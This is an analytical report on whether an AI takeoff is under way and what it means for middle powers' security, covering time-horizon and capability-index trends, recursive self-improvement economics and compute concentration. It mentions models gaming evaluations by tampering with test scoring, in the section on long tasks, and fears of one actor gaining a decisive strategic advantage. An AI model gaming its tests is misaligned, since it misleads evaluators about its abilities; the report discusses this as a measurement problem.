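# Is an AI takeoff under way, and what would it mean for the security of middle powers?

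## What is an AI takeoff, and which states are middle powers?

An AI takeoff is a period in which the capability of artificial intelligence grows much faster than before, usually because AI is helping to build better AI. Writers have applied the word to processes lasting from minutes to centuries, so whether a takeoff is under way depends a good deal on which meaning is used. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the leading systems. A middle power is any other state with real economic, military or technological weight. Such states have to plan for a takeoff, or for the absence of one, with little direct involvement in building the leading systems.

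A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can lose that status within months. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and each use of the finished model takes further compute. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A closed model's parameters stay on servers belonging to the developer or its partners, and users reach the model over the internet on terms that the developer or its government can change.

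### From Good's machine to a gradual but steep takeoff

The argument behind the word "takeoff" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

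The premises get him as far as the first better machine. Whether an explosion comes after it depends on how hard the next improvement is, and the next. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took up Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast it as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment": how much more intelligence does a system gain by putting its present intelligence back into its own design? The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same question the form of a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets it out:

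Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Once the system does some of the work itself, optimization power grows along with its intelligence. But recalcitrance may grow too. If each improvement makes the system 50% more productive but the next improvement twice as hard, progress slows down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that ideas may become harder to find, or that the self-improvement loop may run short of something AI cannot supply.

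Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists his categories as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In a fast takeoff, governments would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

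Many readers never accepted the idea of a fast takeoff. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses it because scientific and engineering projects do not run on a timescale of hours or days. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a training run for a frontier model can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model after training it, without starting again. Three months is therefore not a strict minimum, but a takeoff within days is still hard to reconcile with how developers build models now.

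Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test, which AI Impacts quotes. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The name "slow" is misleading. Output in Christiano's scenario climbs without a sudden jump, but doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy now.

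*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test, which is that technical progress can be gradual while its effect on output is abrupt. Suppose that the part of the economy that AI drives starts at a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold each year, while everything else stands still. Although the technology advances at the same rate throughout, total output rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second and more than 80% in the third, so a finance ministry watching GDP would get its warning very late.

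Chan and colleagues estimate the speed of a gradual but steep takeoff, assuming that AI has taken over all AI research and that nothing else limits progress. In their central case, the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, the pace is ten times today's. This would count as a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. The calculation rests on historical data from three fields of AI research, and for two of them the margin of error includes values at which progress would slow down instead.

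### Three senses of "under way"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started". Some readers accused him of hype. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Altman was describing scientists who use AI to help them develop better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said plainly that it was not a system rewriting its own code. He and his critics may not have disagreed about any fact. It helps to distinguish three claims: that AI progress has sped up, that AI is assisting AI research, and that the acceleration sustains itself.

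The weakest of these claims, a faster trend, is that measured progress has sped up, whatever the cause. Confirming it requires a measure that stays the same over several years and a slope that steepens. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person takes. The case would be much stronger if a second measure, built on different tasks, showed the same change. A constant slope would refute the claim. A steeper slope on one benchmark alone is not convincing evidence, because developers may have trained their models for that benchmark.

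AI-assisted research means that AI does a measurable share of the work of building its successors, under human direction. The evidence for it has to come from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues cite the American developer Anthropic's count of its own research and development work. The share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A controlled experiment that gave the AI to some research teams, withheld it from similar teams, and compared their progress would be better evidence than a company's own count. If the teams with AI got no further, the claim that AI was doing a measurable share of the research would fail, even if AI had written most of their code.

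Self-sustaining acceleration is the strongest claim. Each improvement speeds up the next, without a matching rise in human effort or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability takes half as much training compute. Hold the number of researchers and the stock of compute fixed, raise *A* by 1%, and look at the rate at which new improvements arrive:

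- If that rate rises by less than 1%, growth gradually fizzles out.
- If it rises by exactly 1%, growth continues at a constant percentage a year.
- If it rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates by itself, for as long as the condition holds.

Nobody can observe this directly while companies keep adding staff and chips, so the economists estimate it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. By their figures, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% and rising. The clearest refutation would be if progress slowed when staff and hardware stopped growing. Full automation of research would not settle the question, because a laboratory with no human researchers can still run into diminishing returns.

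The trend can speed up without self-sustaining acceleration, as a hypothetical case shows. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the index gains about 4.5 points each time the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute doubles. Suppose human researchers triple efficiency every year and training compute initially doubles every year. Investors then put in more money, and training compute grows fivefold every year. The index's annual gain rises from about 12 points to about 18, so progress is 50% faster even though AI has done none of the research. When the money runs out and training compute stops growing, the gain drops to about 7 points a year, whereas under self-sustaining acceleration it would have kept rising.

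### Where the developers, the compute and the researchers are

Compute is the most concentrated of the three. *The AI Balance of Power* by Adam Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI, and a cluster is a large group of them working together.) *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) in February 2026, also gives the two countries around 90% of supercomputing capacity. These shares may have changed since. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which would make it about five times as large in October 2026 as in May 2025.

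Counts of AI models also show the United States and China ahead, though the totals vary by source. Segal gives 40 notable models for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and three for Europe. ECFR credits the United States and China with 73 cutting-edge models in the same year and the rest of the world with 13. Both counts predate today's frontier models. Segal names three private American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of AI innovation. Funding explains much of this, since American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

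Researchers are more mobile than data centres. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, and the United States attracts the most talented ones. He gives no date for either claim.

Location is also a poor guide to control. Google DeepMind's London laboratory counts as British talent, but the American company Alphabet owns it. A data centre in Abu Dhabi may run American chips under an American export licence.

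### How unlike the middle powers are

Writers disagree on which states are middle powers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* defines them as the advanced economies that are keeping their options on AI strategy open, and names Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. ECFR adds Australia, Britain and South Korea. Segal includes the Gulf states, which ECFR leaves out, and both count the European Union as a single member although it is not a state. None of them names Brazil, which has one of the world's ten or so largest economies and easily fits the broad definition.

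Six examples give an idea of the range.

| State | Nuclear weapons | Alliance | Place in the chip supply chain | Domestic AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | None of its own | NATO | ASML, the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips | Small companies, none at the frontier |
| South Korea | None | Defence treaty with the United States | Samsung and SK Hynix, leading makers of the memory in AI chips | Naver, LG and others train their own models |
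| United Kingdom | Own arsenal | NATO | Chip design, above all Arm, which SoftBank of Japan controls | Google DeepMind (American-owned) and younger companies |
| India | Own arsenal | No formal military alliance | Many design engineers, a young manufacturing industry | Sarvam AI and other start-ups |
| United Arab Emirates | None | Close defence partner of the United States | Buyer of chips and host of data centres | G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, maker of the open-weight Falcon models |
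| Brazil | None | Rio Treaty of 1947, with the United States and other American states | Marginal | Maritaca AI and other small companies |

Few of these states have both military strength and an important place in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and South Korea make things that the American and Chinese AI industries cannot easily do without, but neither has nuclear weapons. India has nuclear weapons but buys its advanced chips abroad. The United Arab Emirates has capital and energy to offer but needs Washington's consent to get the hardware. Brazil is large but has few of these other advantages. General advice to "middle powers" therefore deserves some suspicion, because the Dutch can threaten to withhold exports, while the same threat from Brazil would carry no weight.

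### What a security position covers

A state's security includes protection from attack, whether by missiles, soldiers or through computer networks, and freedom from coercion, meaning the ability to refuse another state's demands without suffering unbearable harm. ECFR gives the example of the United States using its technological dominance to press Britain, a close ally, for trade and regulatory concessions. Companies can apply similar pressure. Segal warns that the large technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

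The last part of the definition is access to the means of defence, which AI has made more pressing. ECFR argues that states need guaranteed access to frontier models to protect themselves effectively from cyberattacks. An attacker with a better model may find flaws that a defender with an older one has missed. This concern explains much of the interest in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run and control without another state's permission. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, uses the term more loosely, for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. Under that definition, a state can have a sovereign AI strategy and still rent its best models from abroad.

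A state can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. British nuclear weapons deter an invasion, for example, but they would not help a London bank whose security team had just lost access to the American AI model it relied on.

How much the gap in access matters depends on which kind of takeoff is under way. If money alone sustains the faster progress, catching up is expensive, but a rich state, or several states together, can buy compute and narrow the gap. If the acceleration sustains itself, it would favour whoever had it first, because the leader's own AI systems would keep widening the lead. Segal expects that middle powers would then never catch up. Some writers go further and fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

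## Has frontier AI progress sped up?

Progress at the frontier has sped up since 2024 on two quite different measures, the length of software tasks that models can complete and a composite score based on dozens of benchmarks. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in late 2025 or 2026, because the best evidence for a second change comes from one company's unreleased models.

### How METR builds a time horizon

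The best-known measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which sets the success rate at one half. METR timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of software and research tasks, from actions of a second or so to projects of many hours. It then ran each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

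P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

In this formula, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a success rate of 50% when *t* equals *h*, and 80% when *t* equals *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so with *b* = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, comes close to that ratio. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is about four hours on the METR chart that the technology writer Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

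A 16-hour horizon means that the model fails half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours, however long the model itself takes. With *b* = 1, the same model would reach 90% reliability only on tasks shorter than about 1 hour 45 minutes, and 99% on tasks of ten minutes.

### From minutes to hours

METR keeps its current estimates on a tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the table below, the values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The value for GPT-2 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

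| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (test date) | at least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for 2025 may be somewhat too high. The margins of error are also wide. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and the corrected estimate is about 12 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks, so Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. METR also said its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6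 Sol were not robust, so the table leaves them out.

Published doubling times for the horizon range from 89 days to about seven months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. In METR's January estimates, the doubling time is 196 days if the series begins in 2019, 131 days if it begins in 2023, and 89 days if it begins in 2024. The seven-month figure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* covers 2019 to early 2025, so it includes the slow years and leaves out the newest models. Anthropic, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later gave figures of about four months.

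The success threshold also matters. The 4.2-month doubling time in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is for METR's 80% horizon, which grows at a different rate from the 50% horizon if the curve relating success rate to task length gets steeper or flatter from one model to the next. METR's March correction matters much less. Lowering the latest value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of six or seven since the start of 2024, which would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to roughly 94.

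Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a statistical objection to the scale itself. The paper re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The apparent surge from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour in early 2025 may be partly due to this flat stretch.

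The speed-up is still there without it, though. The horizon doubled every six or seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, a range well above the flat stretch.

METR extended its tasks again in November 2026. The new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The same article says some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

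### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

Time horizons are measured on one family of tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. According to Epoch AI, it combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The method is like comparing students who sat different exams. If enough students sat more than one, a statistician can estimate how hard each exam was and how able each student is. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is only meaningful when compared with another model's. Older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

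Epoch AI calculated from data going back to December 2021 that the frontier score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A later Epoch AI calculation gives 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this training.

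The earlier rate is less reliable. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the slow period includes an odd plateau. GPT-4 held the top score for nearly a year after March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point.

Other measures support the index. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, including METR's time horizons and a composite of mathematics tests. METR's horizons grew about 40% faster from October 2024. This confirms the faster trend on a second set of tasks, although both the index and METR's horizons favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

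The two scales also imply similar rates of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to the later readings of METR's series. By this rule, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so the horizon can grow from hours to days at a constant doubling time, without any further acceleration.

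Epoch's scores kept rising at a nearly constant rate in 2026. They rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Including the September score of 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the rate since December to about 16. These rates are imprecise because each score has a 90% interval of two or three points either way. If the errors are independent, the gain from December to June is compatible with anything from about 7 to 23 points a year. The index is evidence of one speed-up, around 2024, but not strong evidence of another in 2026.

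### A second speed-up at Anthropic?

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result: since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own estimate is 1.88, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The company had earlier described a one-time jump but now thinks a change in slope fits better.

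Epoch's public scores show a similar pattern. Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic began the first period in the lead, fell three points behind OpenAI, and then overtook it. The best score from any company rose by about 16 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second. Most of the acceleration in Anthropic's public scores therefore came from falling behind and then catching up, which is also Naam's view.

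In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. That may be right, but outsiders cannot test those models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A second speed-up at one company is plausible, but nobody has yet shown one across the industry.

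### Cyber tasks

Progress has exceeded its earlier trend by the most in computer security. AISI applies METR's approach to a narrow set of cyber tasks, measuring a task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year, so a defence ministry using the November estimate would have planned for less than half the growth implied by the February one.

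Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not claim to know whether they are the start of a faster trend, and two models are too few to fit a new trend line with any confidence.

The 4.7-month figure is for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The limit keeps models comparable, but a real attacker can use more tokens, so the measured horizon may understate what the model can do.

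The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The firm found that offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Both studies found faster growth after 2024, though they differ on the exact rate.

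### Benchmarks overtaken within months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles, like video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9% using a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and manages its memory. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because it comes from the harness the foundation uses for every company's models. OpenAI claims that Astra saturates the benchmark, meaning that the test can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, but Astra had not done so on the foundation's harness.

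Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose almost as fast. When the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the new version in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions, but the change in problems cannot explain so large a gap.

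These dramatic climbs are weak evidence of acceleration, even if no developer trained for the tests. A percentage score cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a model family that improves at a steady rate will score near zero while nearly all the problems are too hard for it, rise quickly as it passes the difficulty of most of them, and then level off. The same pattern appears on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points on it in one year and concludes that capability is outpacing the benchmarks.

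Some tests have stayed difficult for longer. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced one that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts, and reported that they struggle to learn from experience.

### Few long tasks, and disputed passes

METR's measurements are least reliable at the longest task lengths, where the newest models score. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the other lengths are estimates. The measured trend also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR changed its task suite and testing software in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

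Another difficulty is that some models cheat by exploiting flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, does 45 honestly and passes another 15 by tampering with the scoring. If the evaluator counts the tampering as failure, the success rate is 45%, and the 50% horizon lies below that length. Counting it as success gives 60%, and dropping those attempts gives 53%, so either choice puts the horizon above that length. With so few long tasks, this choice can move a leading model's horizon by hours.

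The tasks are also all self-contained, as METR (2026) points out, whereas most projects that take a person months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human. So if a model reached a three-year horizon, it would still be unclear whether it could do three years of someone's job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but much of the data there was less robust.

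### Does the progress carry over to messy work?

Even within programming, a model can pass a test without doing useful work. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and automated tests check the results. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that the people who maintain such projects would reject about half of the fixes that pass, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

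Naam presents the most direct challenge to the METR series. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at real tasks inside the companies, sorted by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam estimates from these figures that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from the capabilities index would give roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

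Part of the gap comes from a difference in how task length is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as much shorter when measured by the time a company's own specialists take. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

A constant gap would not affect the rate of progress, since a model that is always 30 times worse at real work than on benchmarks improves equally fast at both. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, the benchmarks are overstating progress as well as ability. But employees choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably hand over harder ones as the models improve. The success rate on tasks of a given length could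 then stay flat while the models got much better. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead the capabilities index. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), one of those two, Claude Fable 5.2, and its less restricted twin, Mythos, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results are compatible because a computer can check every line of a formal proof, while an Epoch report needs someone to decide what is worth including.

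Models showed the same weakness on METR's November tasks. Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had the models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful. AI researchers ordinarily have to design good evaluations as well as write code, which these models excel at.

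## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

The METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic concluded that AI probably caused most of the recent speed-up there. If they are right, at least one leading developer is already using AI to assist its research. It is harder to tell whether the process can sustain itself, because each improvement gives the company AI systems that are better at research but also uses up some of the easier ideas.

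### How the feedback loop works

A short formula captures that trade-off. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency, and let *R* be the effort that goes into research:

Growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Cunningham and colleagues take this form from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. The constant *c* only sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort would make software grow twice as fast, but researchers duplicate one another's work, so λ is probably below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* slows growth by 29% unless research effort rises.

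As long as people do all the research, *R* rises only when companies hire staff or buy equipment. Steady progress then takes more and more effort, as economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient might let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so assume *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes *c* · *A*^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with β = 0.5, in which the first doubling takes a year.

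| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 107% | 22 months | 14 years |

Growth in the first row accelerates by itself, but only slowly. A steep takeoff requires λ to exceed β by a wider margin. In the central case from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to a λ about 0.4 larger than β.

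Nobody has measured λ and β precisely, but past data give a rough idea of their ratio. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the ratio is 1, on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. They also cite estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which differ in the size of the models and in how much of the development process they cover. If research effort still triples, the ratio could be from 0.4 to 2.1. Past data are therefore too uncertain to show whether progress at a fully automated laboratory would speed up or slow down.

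### What could slow the loop

AI research needs compute as well as labour, but the simple model includes only AI labour. Researchers use compute to run experiments, in which they train trial versions of an AI model to see which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on AI labour and experimental compute, so that *R* is the square root of the two multiplied together. If the stock of chips stays the same, doubling AI labour raises *R* by only 41%. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* would then take 15% longer than the last, so scarce compute alone would turn acceleration into a slowdown. It is unclear how realistic this is. The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, but their results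 were inconclusive.

More AI labour may also do less than the model assumes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looks at experiments in which many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) work in parallel. He finds that they solve many problems faster, but that their ability to solve harder problems improves little and may stop improving altogether. He acknowledges that there have been few such experiments.

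The steps that AI has not sped up also limit the pace of research, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI made 80% of research instantaneous, the other 20% would still cap the overall speed-up at a factor of five. Writing the code for a three-month training run faster does not shorten the run itself. At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

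AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would cut the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress would meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stall.

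Data may run short as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material in mathematics and coding, where it is easier to check an answer than to find one. A company can generate many problems and keep only those with correct solutions. Other fields depend more on human data, or on new methods that learn from fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term, with software and mathematics advancing much faster than messier work.

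However, better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, which makes the next models better. This loop is plainly operating already, and it can speed up progress even if λ is below β. But it depends on a growing stock of hardware, so the acceleration is not self-sustaining.

### What the developers have counted

The best-known figure on AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines merged to production that it could attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the attribution has gaps and ordinary software automatically generated some of the other lines.

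The volume of code is a poor measure of progress, though. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 people from its research teams in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

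Its figure for the share of research work done with only high-level human supervision, which reached 26% in August, is more relevant. But by Amdahl's law, fully automating 26% of the work would speed up the whole by at most 35%. Any larger speedup has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

Anthropic tests each new Claude release on a small research task. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task stayed the same, so the models can be compared fairly, but Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training. How much faster the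 code can get depends on how inefficient it was to begin with.

AI's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in. If the two kinds were equally common, following Mythos Preview every time would improve on the human choice in about 42% of cases.

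In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the stronger model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using compute that cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

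OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. This measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours finding an improvement.

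The same announcement contains reasons for caution. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so it isn't clear how much of the increase the agents caused.

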